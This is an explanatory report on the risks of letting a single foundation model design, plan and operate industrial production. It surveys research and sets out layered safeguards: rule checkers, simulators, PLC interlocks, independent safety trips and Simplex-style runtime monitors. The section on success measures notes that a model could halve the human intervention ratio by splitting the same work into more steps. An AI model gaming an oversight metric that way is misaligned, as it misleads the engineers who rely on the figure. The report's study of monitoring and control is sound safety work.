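# Risks of letting one general-purpose AI model design, plan and run industrial production

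## From one model per task to one model for the whole job

Manufacturers have used artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, mostly as narrow models that can each do only one job, such as finding scratches on painted panels or estimating when a bearing will fail. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can apply to many tasks. Examples include language models and vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Some manufacturing researchers propose that a single foundation model should take a request in plain language, design the product, plan its production and operate the machines. Zheng, Geng and Xu (2026) describe this idea at length in *Foundation model-based generative AI for smart manufacturing* and call such a model a "self-contained service provider".

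The risks depend on what the model would replace. Part of that is software, and much of the rest is occasions when engineers check one another's work and find mistakes.

### What controls a factory

Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the equipment that runs a factory. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

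The lowest layer consists of sensors, which measure properties such as temperature and position, and actuators, such as motors and valves. A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects the two. It is an industrial computer that runs fixed control logic for a machine or process in real time. It reads the sensors, runs its program, sets the motors and valves accordingly and starts again, usually many times a second. The program stays the same until an engineer changes it, so engineers can work out in advance what the machine will do for a given set of readings. Foundation models fit badly at this level. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the models respond slowly and that their outputs vary by chance, whereas industrial control needs fixed timing and repeatable behaviour.

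Safety functions, such as emergency stops and pressure trips, bring equipment to a safe state and are usually separate from ordinary control. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes on the NIST guide, lists safety instrumented systems, which handle emergency shutdown, as a separate type of system alongside PLCs. If a programming mistake in a PLC leaves the heater on a pressure vessel running, a pressure trip with its own sensor and logic still cuts the heat, because it takes no instructions from the PLC. Functional safety standards grade such functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, according to how often they are allowed to fail. Interlocks do a related job on individual machines, such as preventing a press from closing while its guard is open.

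The layer above the machines is production-management software. A manufacturing execution system (MES) releases work to the shop floor and tracks it, while an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system handles orders, stock, purchasing and cost. Researchers are already proposing agents for this layer, which are systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or machines. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that would draw up a new schedule after a rush order or a breakdown and pass it to the MES.

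Designers draw the part, process planners choose the machines and the order of operations, control engineers write the PLC programs, and technicians keep production running. Each of them receives work from someone else and has reason to object to problems in it. For example, a planner who gets a drawing with a wall too thin to mould will send it back. These objections catch many mistakes, though they aren't a formal safety system.

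Governments have begun to treat adding AI to this arrangement as a risk in itself. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, signed CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The dangers that CISA asks operators of critical infrastructure to manage include ways to bypass safety processes and process models that drift over time until they no longer match the plant.

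### The four-stage method and its tests

Narrow AI enters a factory by a fairly settled route, which Zheng and colleagues divide into four stages:

1. **Need clarification.** Someone states what the plant wants in the plant's own terms: say, fewer cracked castings reaching customers.
2. **Problem abstraction.** Experts turn the need into something a model can compute, such as sorting photographs of castings into cracked and sound.
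3. **Model development.** Specialists build a data set, then design a model and train it on the data.
4. **Solution integration.** Engineers connect the model to the existing systems and devices, in this case the camera, the conveyor and the gate that pushes rejects aside.

Zheng and colleagues describe the work at each stage and say little about testing, but the division of labour suggests where people would find mistakes. A production manager can reject a badly stated need, such as a request for a crack detector when most complaints concern warped castings. A foundry engineer can object to the abstraction, because a photograph of the surface doesn't show cracks inside the casting. The developers can hold back part of the data set and count the model's errors on castings it has never seen. At integration, the plant can run the model on the line before letting it reject anything, which tends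 to reveal problems with lighting, vibration or timing that were not in any data set.

Task-specific validation uses held-back data and line trials to test a system on the exact task, equipment and conditions of its intended use before it is used there. The result is deliberately limited to that use, so a detector that has passed on iron castings in one foundry has not yet been validated for aluminium castings in another.

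Using a separate model for each task means repeating work. Every new problem needs its own data, model design and training, and Zheng and colleagues complain that the effort on one task does nothing for the next. They add that the quality of the result depends heavily on which experts designed the model, and that a narrow model can only improve on a solution its designers have already conceived. Zhang, Dereck and colleagues (2023) had already made part of this case in *Large Scale Foundation Models for Intelligent Manufacturing Applications*, arguing that small custom models generalise poorly and handle tasks in a scattered, loosely coupled way. Factories collect plenty of data, they wrote, but much of it is noisy, unevenly distributed and without the labels that training requires. One system in their survey deals with ice on wind-turbine blades and another with the remaining life of bearings.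 If problems this specific each need their own model, a large manufacturer might end up maintaining many of them. The complaint about repeated work is plausible, but Zheng and colleagues don't estimate how much effort is wasted, and some of the work they count as redundant also serves as testing.

### Five levels of use

Zheng and colleagues sort the uses of foundation models in manufacturing into five levels, based on how deeply the model is involved in the work. They collected 202 articles from 2022 to 2025 and assigned levels to the 158 that reported an original system or method with experiments.

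| Level | What the model does | Its place in the four-stage method | An example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conversational assistance | Answers questions, retrieves documents and drafts code for a person | Need clarification and problem abstraction | A chatbot that helps port operators identify hazards | 71 |
| 2. Data enrichment | Generates artificial data and virtual environments | Building the data set | Simulation models of logistics systems, made from verbal descriptions | 13 |
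| 3. Model enhancement | Improves the structure, inputs or explanations of narrow models | Training the model | Fault diagnosis from vibration signals with a fine-tuned language model | 15 |
| 4. Solution orchestration | Acts as an agent, running predefined tasks with existing tools and machines | Integration | Agents that write tool paths and machine code for industrial simulations | 27 |
| 5. Innovation creation | Produces new designs, methods or production systems as a self-contained service provider | Replaces the method | A system that turns speech into an object and plans the robot movements to build it | 32 |

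From conversational assistance up to solution orchestration, the model speeds up part of the four-stage method but leaves the method in place. At the innovation creation level, the method disappears. In the design that Zheng and colleagues propose, and tried out on a 3D-printed phone stand, the user writes a prompt and the model produces a product design. The model uses the prompt and the design to make a production plan, then uses the plan to write instructions for each machine. Meanwhile, it also reads the sensor data and manages maintenance of the production system.

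Zheng and colleagues do not list the human checks that this would remove, but they are fairly easy to infer from the four-stage method. The check on the need is lost because the model interprets the prompt itself and adds requirements that the user never stated, on ergonomics or waste for example. No colleague agrees a specification before design begins. No expert chooses the abstract problem either, so nobody settles beforehand what would count as a right answer. There is no test on held-back data, because the model moves from task to task without retraining and the plant therefore never builds a data set for the task. At integration, the model deals with unexpected events by reasoning about them, instead of using error-handling routines that an engineer wrote and could test in advance. Finally, designers, planners and machine operators no longer raise objections to each other's work, because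 one model does all of it.

The only people left are the user who made the request and whoever inspects the finished product. The proposed measures of success also reward less human involvement. The human intervention ratio divides the number of manual corrections by the number of steps the model generated, so every correction worsens it, including one that stops a machine from damaging itself. Another measure is the share of tasks that the system completes autonomously.

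Zheng and colleagues do not propose abolishing all safeguards, but they leave open whether independent safety functions would stay outside the model. They call for industry benchmarks of safety and reliability, and for research on building safety protocols into the model's own inference. However, a rule inside the model would not be independent of it in the way a separate pressure trip is.

Other scales use the same numbers for different things. Ren and colleagues' scale also has five levels, from tool assistance to agents that improve their own skills and strategies. Its most advanced agents remain subject to validation procedures and human governance, and its agents that work across several processes still need supervision in high-risk operations. A level 5 system on this scale would therefore keep checks that a level 5 system on Zheng and colleagues' scale could do without.

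### How mature the systems are

The 32 studies of innovation creation are not a sign that a model for the whole job is nearly here. Most of them concern product design, which according to Zheng and colleagues needs little contact with other machinery, so a study can reach the top level because its design is new, even though the model never operated anything. A few go further, including one project that turns text prompts into manufacturing instructions and another that plans entire factory layouts and then tests them in simulation. Zheng and colleagues place all of this work at the proof-of-concept stage. They also report that solution orchestration, where agents do run equipment, has not spread beyond isolated pilot cells and tasks with generous tolerances.

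Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) made a more formal estimate in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*. They searched four databases in September 2025, screened 2,341 publications and kept 88. Each paper had to describe a concrete application in which a foundation model took part in control or decisions and the system acted autonomously and did more than produce text. They then graded each system by technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in operation).

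| Readiness band | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research (TRL 1–3) | 14 | 15.9% |
| Development (TRL 4–6) | 66 | 75.0% |
| Deployment (TRL 7–9) | 8 | 9.1% |

Even the 9.1% is a generous measure of factory use, because the deployment band includes system prototypes as well as systems in routine operation, and the eight papers in it may not concern factories. Only 19 of the 88 papers concern production and manufacturing control, while the largest group, with 34, covers areas such as power grids, cloud computing and transport. Of the 230 purposes that Henkel and colleagues recorded across the papers, 71 were helping a user, 23 were control and 15 were planning, so agents that help people are much better represented in this literature than agents that could take over from them. Planning made up 6.5% of the purposes, compared with 35.6% in an earlier survey of conventional industrial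 agents. Henkel and colleagues tentatively suggest that unreliable output may explain the difference.

A count of papers shows what researchers build and publish, and therefore how much public evidence a cautious plant manager could consult. It does not show how often the systems fail or what share of factories use them, so the three-quarters figure applies only to publications. Henkel and colleagues point out that companies often keep working systems confidential and have little incentive to publish once a prototype has become a product, which would make deployment look rarer than it is. Their review also excluded purely conceptual papers, so early ideas are underrepresented too. The readiness grades are partly guesswork, because many papers never state a level and the reviewers had to infer one from the description of the tests.

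In addition, 80 of the 88 papers date from 2024 or 2025, so they tested models at least a year older than those available in October 2026, and general capability has risen quickly since. Better models would presumably help with some of the failures. But Henkel and colleagues see integration, response time and safety assurance as the main bottlenecks, and engineers would still have to connect a more capable model to old machines and prove that a shutdown will work.

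Later evidence is more limited. Zheng and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2025 and also conclude that most studies are exploratory and few are validated industrial deployments. Ren and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe industrial applications as early-stage and often dependent on predefined workflows, although this is their judgement rather than a count. Neither group describes a plant in which one model takes a product from request through design and planning into routine production. A company may have gone further without publishing its work, and these reviews would not cover it.

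### Three positions

There are at least three possible views of the proposal given this evidence. Zheng and colleagues would work towards giving the model the whole job because they expect future foundation models to understand the physical world well enough to do it. A middle position, close to the architecture of Ren and colleagues, is to let the model plan and request actions but keep every command that affects a physical process subject to the equipment's own control logic and safety interlocks. The most cautious position is that the plant should validate the system on each task, with the actual machines, materials and conditions, before the system acts there.

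## The case for giving one model the whole job

Zheng and colleagues, who make this case most fully, argue that a general model could eventually do the work of many narrow ones, and that this would remove several problems that remain however good the narrow models become. They present the idea as a direction for research and ask readers to challenge it. Supporters do not claim that current models can run a factory.

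### One model instead of many

The most obvious saving is in development, since a plant would no longer have to build and maintain dozens of separate models. Small firms might gain the most. Zheng and colleagues note that most manufacturers cannot afford to train a large model, and that even fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a firm's own data) is often too expensive for smaller ones. A general model that worked without either step could give a small workshop abilities that only large companies can now pay for.

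Zheng and colleagues also expect the model to take over much of the integration work. They say it could even pass information between devices that use different communication protocols, so nobody would have to unify the protocols. Elsewhere in the article, though, they call the variety of proprietary interfaces a formidable barrier and ask for standard layers that translate the model's output into exact machine commands. Someone would have to build and test those layers, so some integration work would remain.

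Another argument is that a shared model would narrow the gap between plants with excellent engineers and plants with mediocre ones. Zheng and colleagues concede that quality would then be "highly dependent on the proficiency of the GenAI" (the generative AI model). The tradeoff is that plants relying on the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas separate teams of engineers will make different ones.

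The most ambitious claim is that the model could find designs that experts would never consider. A narrow model might find the best thickness for a bracket, whereas a foundation model could in principle suggest replacing the bracket with something else. As an early sign, Zheng and colleagues cite work in which generative AI tools helped to design actuators with complex shapes for 4D printing, a process whose products change shape after printing. But they also describe a "creative plateau". Because the models learn from past designs, they tend to return to safe and familiar solutions, and many of their designs have little functional novelty. Zheng and colleagues hope that future research will overcome this with a "unified world model" that has a scientific understanding of both the physical world and human society, but manufacturers cannot buy such a model today.

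Zheng and colleagues would also have the model balance production goals against workers' wellbeing, the environment and the interests of society. Engineers usually handle such trade-offs with mathematical optimisation, which lets them give each goal an explicit weight. The model would instead reason about the goals in words. That might capture considerations that are hard to express as numbers, but a manager who disagreed with the balance would have no weight to inspect or change. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that getting consistent trade-offs this way is an unsolved problem.

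### Small runs and scarce workers

The economic argument gets stronger as production runs get shorter. Suppose it costs $50,000 to build and test a narrow model for one part. That adds five cents to the cost of each part in a run of a million, but $500 in a run of a hundred.

*Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Customised consumer goods, personalised medical devices and regional differences in regulation all increase the number of planning decisions needed for each unit of output. Having people make all these decisions is expensive, and software with a fixed workflow tends to fail when conditions change. A system that could work out a new plan for each order would avoid both problems.

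However, the $50,000 in the illustration pays for testing as well as building. If testing accounts for half of it, and the plant still has to test the general model on each new part, the cost per part in a run of a hundred falls from $500 to $250. It approaches zero only if the plant stops testing the model on each new part. The case for short runs therefore depends heavily on whether the model's success on other tasks can replace that test.

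Supporters of industrial AI also point to labour shortages. An article in Observer, a US news site, says American manufacturers will need to fill 3.8 million jobs over the next ten years and that the workforce is ageing. The article promotes agents from the technology company Fujitsu, and its figure counts all the jobs to be filled, not just those that will stay empty. The agents watch camera footage and warn workers about hazards, and the article recommends starting with a single facility and a clearly defined use. Even if the shortage is as bad as the article suggests, it mainly supports giving workers better assistance, which is a much smaller step than having one model run the whole plant.

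Zhang is also wary of treating the loss of planning jobs as a benefit. In earlier waves of automation, many displaced workers moved into supervision, planning and engineering. The new agents would take over those jobs too, and Zhang sees no obvious higher-level factory work for displaced workers to move into.

### Agent manufacturing

Zhang uses the term "agent manufacturing" for production in which reasoning by foundation-model agents is the main means of coordination. The paper is mostly about the work of interpreting orders, assigning jobs, tracing faults and settling conflicts, and less about physical labour. It sets six conditions:

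1. The agents accept goals in natural language or another open form, without a fixed list of possible requests.
2. They break goals into plans that look further ahead than any control logic already in the system.
3. They use machines, software and other agents as tools, including tools that did not feature in their training.
4. They negotiate with one another instead of only following a central schedule.
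5. They remember earlier jobs and adapt their behaviour accordingly.
6. People can override the agents, take over difficult cases and audit decisions at defined points.

A system that meets only some of the conditions is a partial or transitional case. For example, a language model might translate requests into a fixed set of actions for a manufacturing execution system. Zhang says such a system fails the condition on open goals and probably the one on long plans.

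Henkel and colleagues reviewed 88 systems and found that only three showed negotiation between agents, a share 39 percentage points lower than in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents. Thirty-seven showed an ability to deal with uncertainty, a share 35 points higher than in the earlier survey. Foundation models seem to have brought agents that cope better with vague or incomplete information, but few researchers have shown them negotiating over shared machines. Some systems may have abilities that their papers did not report.

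Unlike the most complete version of the proposal, Zhang's requires human control. Zhang argues that people should continue to set goals, approve risky actions and audit the results however capable the agents become, because someone has to be accountable.

Zhang distinguishes between thin and thick autonomy. An agent with thin autonomy makes choices within a fixed protocol. In a conventional scheduling system, an agent that represents a machine can bid for a job or decline it, but the designer has already decided what messages it can send, how bidding works and what counts as a good schedule. An agent with thick autonomy can change the protocol while the system is running. It might propose an arrangement the designer never considered, or decide that a goal no longer makes sense and renegotiate it.

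Zhang illustrates this with a manufacturer of custom medical-device housings that receives an order due in eleven weeks. A design agent finds two features that would be hard to mould and suggests alternatives, and a human engineer approves one. A scheduling agent then finds that the best press is busy, so the agents renegotiate and split a job between two machines. During the third short run, a quality agent detects that one dimension is drifting. It flags an unstable mould temperature after a recent chiller service as a possible cause and sends a maintenance agent a request to check. Zhang presents the example as a composite of the near future and says that no deployed industrial system fully has any of these abilities.

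Splitting the job shows both the appeal and the danger of thick autonomy. The order may arrive on time, but the second press might need different settings to hold the same tolerance, and nobody may have tested that combination. According to Zhang, designers of older multi-agent systems largely kept them safe by limiting what the agents could do. That does not work for agents that can invent new arrangements, and functional safety standards assume control logic that engineers can analyse exhaustively. Zhang also warns that agents may make choices that are sensible individually but work badly together, and that people may struggle to trace a decision through several agents.

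Zhang says the technology is not ready for unsupervised industrial deployment. One piece of evidence is a test of a vision-language-action model, a foundation model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Even after industrial fine-tuning, it succeeded in only about 60% of simple grasping tasks, and it misplaced objects by as much as 2.2 cm in tasks that required precision. Zhang adds that making current models larger may never be enough.

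The paper describes one commercial success, a Siemens project with PepsiCo, with a reported 20% increase in throughput and 10–15% reduction in capital spending. Those gains came from agents that helped reconfigure facilities and checked the changes in simulation first. This is evidence that agents can be valuable in planning, but it is little evidence on whether to hand production over to them.

### The phone-stand experiment

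Other researchers had already linked some of the steps between a request and a finished object. In *Making Physical Objects with Generative AI and Robotic Assembly*, Kyaw, Jeon and colleagues (2025) worked on turning AI-generated 3D models into real objects, which they say remains a challenge because of physical constraints. *Prompt-to-Parts* (2025) describes a way to turn a plain-language prompt into assembly instructions. It claims that the method scales to thousands of parts, but leaves physics-aware validation and learning from physical tests for later work.

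Zheng and colleagues tried to run the chain from start to finish. They asked for a desk stand that would hold an iPhone 16 and let it charge while in use. Several agents shared the work, all of them using Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and they had control of a desktop 3D printer. The process had four phases:

1. A requirements agent read the request and added constraints of its own, because its standing instructions told it to consider people and the environment. It specified a 60-degree angle to reduce neck strain and a frame with large cutouts to save plastic.
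2. A design agent wrote a script for OpenSCAD, a program that builds 3D shapes from code.
3. A sustainability agent hollowed out the inside of the shape in imitation of bone and left a solid skin to carry the load. This reduced the use of filament, the plastic that the printer melts, by 30.1% compared with a solid counterpart.
4. A printing agent used conventional software to convert the shape into machine instructions, sent them to the printer and started the job.

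The finished stand matched the dimensions of the phone, had the right angle and included an opening for the cable. Physical testing showed that the front lip is too shallow to hold the phone steadily and that the opening is not tall enough for the head of the charger. Zheng and colleagues blame the model's limited spatial reasoning. The defects matter because the user asked for a stand that holds a phone and lets it charge, and this one does neither well. Anyone who had held a charger against the design would probably have noticed the lack of room.

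Zheng and colleagues report a 30.1% saving but do not compare their stand with an ordinary print. People rarely print a phone stand as a solid block. MakerWorld's *Phone Stand*, a hobbyist design, has a print profile with two walls and 15% infill, so most of the inside is empty. If the baseline was completely solid, the saving over a print like this could be much smaller than 30.1%, or there could be none.

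No one calculated how the hollowing affected the stand's strength, either. Engineers would normally use finite element analysis, which divides a shape into small pieces and computes how each responds to a load, but the system had no physics engine to do this. Changing a shape can easily weaken it. MIT's *Generative AI tool helps 3D print personal items that sustain daily use* describes research in which only about 26% of 3D models remained structurally viable after an AI system restyled them. Restyling is different from hollowing, so we can't use that figure to estimate how likely this stand is to break. But for a load-bearing machine part, the missing calculation would be a good reason not to use the part.

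Zheng and colleagues conclude that their framework can manage the whole cycle from design to manufacture, but that it currently suits concept design and prototyping. Production-ready systems would need much better spatial reasoning, especially where parts fit together. The experiment supports the claim about prototyping better than the claim about the whole cycle. It showed that agents can turn a sentence into a physical object without human help, but it covered one product on one printer, with no fixtures to design, no choice between machines and no schedule to keep. It barely tested the production planning and maintenance that the framework includes.

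Newer models may do better. PC Gamer's *AI did a surprisingly good job with designing a rack* reports that an Anthropic employee used Claude Fable to design a three-tray rack for computer mainboards, then printed it and assembled it from the model's instructions in July 2026. This is encouraging because the mainboards had to fit their trays, but it is a single success that an employee of the model's developer chose to share.

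*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, in which 30 AI systems were given the names and pictures of 200 objects and their designs were assessed in simulation. OpenAI's recent model GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions between parts but only 19.2 for whether the object could operate as intended. Claude Opus 5 had the highest operability score in the results table, at 22.1. The gap between designs that look right and designs that work therefore persists in newer models than the one in the phone-stand experiment.

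Liu and colleagues also found that stating the functional requirements raised operability by 12.0 points on average, whereas letting the models revise their work over several rounds improved scores by only about 2% overall. Engineers write down these requirements when they clarify a need, a step that the single-prompt proposal would leave to the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that future agents could look up the requirements or ask the user for them. Users could then still make short requests without the model having to guess.

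### Measures of success

Zheng and colleagues propose six measures of how well a system fits their vision. Two concern innovation. The novelty index is 1 minus a design's similarity to the nearest existing design, and the improvement ratio is the gain in performance over a baseline, divided by the baseline. The table shows the other four, which concern general skill and independence from people. "Zero-shot" here means the model gets no extra training for the task.

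| Measure | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot task success rate | Successful tasks ÷ all unseen tasks | Does the model succeed at new tasks? |
| Cross-task performance retention | Performance on unseen tasks ÷ performance on trained tasks | How much skill carries over? |
| Human intervention ratio | Manual corrections ÷ steps generated | How much help does the system need? |
| End-to-end completion rate | Successful autonomous workflows ÷ all tasks | Can it finish the job alone? |

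Zheng and colleagues do not report these four values for the phone stand, but their experiment illustrates where the measures could mislead.

A task counts as a zero-shot success if its output satisfies constraints that someone set in advance, so the success rate depends on which constraints they chose. The stand would pass if the constraints were the phone's dimensions, the 60-degree angle and an opening for the cable, but it would fail if they also included holding the phone steadily and leaving room for the charger.

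Cross-task retention has a different problem. Because it is a ratio, a weaker model can score higher. A model that scores 95% on trained tasks and 76% on unseen ones has a retention of 0.8, while a model that scores 50% on both has a retention of 1.0, despite being worse on both kinds of task. It can also be hard to decide which tasks are unseen when a model has learned from a huge body of text and images.

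The human intervention ratio is the easiest measure to misread. If ten steps in a 200-step workflow contain errors, a careful technician corrects all ten, for a ratio of 0.05. If a distracted technician corrects only two, the ratio falls to 0.01, which looks like an improvement although eight errors remain in the product. Skill atrophy, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a risk, could lower the ratio in the same way. A model could also halve it by dividing the same work into twice as many steps. Nobody intervened in the phone-stand experiment, so its ratio would be zero, although both defects remained in the finished object.

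The phone stand has an end-to-end completion rate of 100% if a task counts as successful when it finishes without a system failure or manual override. Zheng and colleagues use that definition of success for a related measure.

The framework also includes a better check, first-pass yield, which is the number of units that pass inspection at the first attempt divided by the number produced. For the phone stand it would presumably be zero out of one, and reporting it next to the completion rate would make the problem obvious. But first-pass yield depends on the inspection, and an inspector who only compared the stand with its design file would have passed it. The same limit applies to automated checks such as the one in *MillBill* (2026). This machining agent simulates its plan, compares the resulting part with the design and uses the differences to revise the plan. Such a check can find a cut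 that goes too deep, but not a lip that was too shallow in the design.

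## The case for letting the model plan inside fixed safety controls

The defects in the phone stand were harmless, but a similar mistake in controlling a furnace or a press could injure someone. Better models may make such mistakes less often, but that would not rule them out. Supporters of the middle position therefore want to limit the damage a mistake can do. They would let the model interpret orders, plan production and request actions, while conventional controls determine which requests reach the machines.

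*The Overlooked Industrial AI Race* (Foster, 2026) describes this as keeping AI "in the loop, not in charge". Foster would keep PLCs and hardwired interlocks in their current roles and give the AI permitted ranges, rate limits and safe states that it cannot override. CISA similarly warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It also asks operators to ensure that every AI-enabled process can return to conventional automation or manual control. Current practice seems even more cautious. TechTarget, a technology news site, reports that industrial agents today mostly coordinate work and recommend actions.

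With fixed safety controls, engineers need to work out which commands the equipment can safely accept, rather than predict how the model will reason. Identifying safe commands is a smaller problem, and one they already solve for conventional machines. Zhang notes that researchers are combining language models with conventionally certified execution, but that nobody has settled which decisions to give the agent.

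### From a request to a moving machine

In a full version of this design, a request passes through five layers:

1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format.
2. A checker, which is ordinary software, compares the proposal with a list of permitted commands and limits.
3. A simulator predicts what the action would do to the process.
4. The PLC carries out the action, using its own control logic and interlocks.
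5. An independent safety function stops the machine if the process still becomes dangerous.

The fixed format matters because software cannot reliably check a paragraph of free text. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, uses a record that states the action, the evidence for it, the fallback and the model's level of authority. At the lowest level the model can only advise. At the next it can propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and at the highest it can propose actions within a predefined operating envelope. The model's authority may shrink when sensors become unreliable, but the model cannot gain authority by claiming to need it. A proposal that fails any essential check is ineligible, however good the rest is. The model can also propose to hold, verify or escalate, which is often the right answer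 when the evidence is poor.

Some systems have no safety check between the model and the controller. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites one in which a language model changes settings on a spray-coating machine. The paper also explains why a checker needs live data from the machine. For example, a command to switch on the heater in a mixing tank is acceptable when the tank is at 40°C but not when it is at 92°C. A checker that receives only the command gets the same text in both cases. If it always gives the same answer, it is wrong in one of them. If it allows the command at random with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* at 40°C and 1 − *q* at 92°C, so on average it still gets only one of the two right. A more intelligent checker would do no better, because the tank's temperature is missing from its input.

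Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of cases like this one and gave them to four small language models to test how much the missing information matters. A model scored a point only if it answered both cases in a pair correctly. No command ran on real or simulated equipment.

| Checker | Command only | Command and rules | Command, rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
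| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Program that applies the rules directly | – | – | 15 |

The few successes without machine state came from random variation between calls. The program's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Taukoor and colleagues used the same rules to define the right answers. Larger models might also match that score. But if engineers can write a rule precisely, they have little reason to have a language model apply it.

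*APEXA* (2026) describes a checker of this kind for an agent that operates instruments at a synchrotron, a large source of X-rays. Before a motor moves, fixed code checks its limit switches, permitted positions and speed, how long the move would take, and whether it would cover more than half of the motor's range. The code runs outside the model, so the same checks apply if the laboratory switches to a different model.

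The simulator can catch problems that a list of limits would miss, such as two settings that are acceptable separately but cause trouble together. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), an action that fails in simulation produces a report of the limits it would violate, and the model uses the report to try again. After a set number of failures, a conservative fallback policy or a human operator takes over.

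The retry loop was tested on randomly generated diagrams of operating states. The model had to plan a route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o's first plan was valid in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the diagram, and with up to five retries it always found a valid one. A much smaller Llama model did so in only 30% of cases on the two largest diagrams. The diagrams did not represent real plants, so the result is stronger evidence that checking and retrying helps than that the method is ready for a factory.

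The simulation has to come from a process model, not from the language model's own estimates. When Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's temperature forecasts with a physics calculation, the forecast for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high, even though the calculated temperature rose only about half a degree between 3 and 30 seconds. Even a process simulator helps only as far as it matches the plant, a condition that *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) states for its own experiments.

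An approved command can still fail at the machine. *PLCWorld* (2026), a set of 100 simulated control tasks, illustrates this with a program that commands a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then lifts. The steps are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything. The PLC, or the software above it, therefore has to read the sensors after each step before allowing the next.

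The PLC is also a weaker safeguard if the same model wrote its program. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent that writes PLC code from a plain-language requirement. The code must then compile and pass tests on a running controller. Those tests can find code that crashes or behaves differently from the stated requirement, but if the agent misread the requirement, its production plan and control program may contain the same error. For the PLC to act as a separate safeguard, engineers would have to write its limits and interlocks, or at least review them independently. The safety function needs the same independence and a certificate covering its own hardware and logic.

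### An oven with five layers

In this invented example, a factory bakes powder-coated parts at 180°C for 20 minutes. Its engineers allow setpoints (the temperatures the oven's controller tries to hold) between 160°C and 200°C, with one change of at most 10°C every 15 minutes.

An order is running late, so the model submits a plan to bake at 215°C for eight minutes. The checker rejects it for exceeding the 200°C limit and returns the reason. The model then submits a plan for 190°C and 16 minutes. This is within the limits, and the simulator predicts that the air will briefly reach 194°C, which the parts can tolerate. The PLC raises the temperature only if the exhaust fan is running. If a fault leaves the heaters on, a separate thermostat cuts their power at 230°C without using the PLC's sensor or program.

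Instead of rejecting the 215°C setpoint, the checker could have lowered it to 190°C, the highest that the 10°C rule permits from 180°C. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a mathematical method for making the smallest correction that keeps a command safe, which works if the model of the process is accurate enough. But a silent correction that is safe for the oven might still spoil the batch. The AI model chose eight minutes for an oven at 215°C, and eight minutes at 190°C may leave the coating soft. It therefore seems better to reject the whole plan and ask for another.

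### Runtime assurance

The checker and simulator act before a command runs, but conditions can change afterwards. Runtime assurance monitors the process while the model is in control and takes control away when necessary. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001). A capable but unverified controller runs the process most of the time. When the process nears the edge of the safe region, a monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft and spacecraft.

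*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the complicated controller's authority without having to verify it fully. The plant can therefore use a model that nobody completely understands, as long as the monitor and backup controller work and the backup takes over early enough.

The oven shows what "early enough" means. Suppose the plant lets the model set the heater power directly and the air must stay below 220°C. At full power the air warms by 6°C a minute. The monitor checks it every 10 seconds, so the temperature can rise by 1°C between checks. After the backup controller turns the heaters off, heat stored in the walls raises the air by up to another 8°C. The monitor must therefore switch at:

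220 − 1 − 8 = 211°C

Because of the margin, the model can never use the range between 211°C and 220°C. If engineers were less sure about the stored heat and allowed 15°C for it, the switching point would fall to 204°C. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) argue more generally that the advanced controller's freedom depends on how precisely engineers can establish the states from which the safe controller can recover. They propose preparing several safe controllers and switching between them according to the situation, and they applied this method to path tracking by mobile robots.

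Simplex also needs a safe state that the backup controller can reach. For an oven, that usually means turning off the heat, even if that ruins the batch. A safe state is harder to reach for a chemical reactor that generates its own heat, because the backup has to keep the cooling running and may have to finish part of the reaction.

Simplex deals with physical variables that a monitor can measure. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) points out that language-model agents fail in other ways, such as reasoning badly or departing from a protocol, and describes adapting methods like Simplex to them as an open question. For example, a temperature monitor would not detect that an agent had scheduled the wrong coating.

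### Results from working systems

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested a related design for the Japanese company Hitachi. Its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece while avoiding a person who entered its workspace. The arm's controller had learned by trial and error, and the researchers surrounded it with protective, monitoring and checking functions that they call a safety envelope. Across 10,000 simulated scenarios, each function made the arm safer, and using them all worked better than using any one. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the controller would have completed safely alone.

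Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no figures for the loss or the gain in safety. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) appear to report the same work in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, and they also conclude that the measures were effective in simulation. The controller was not a foundation model, so the result supports the safety design but does not show that a language model would run the arm well.

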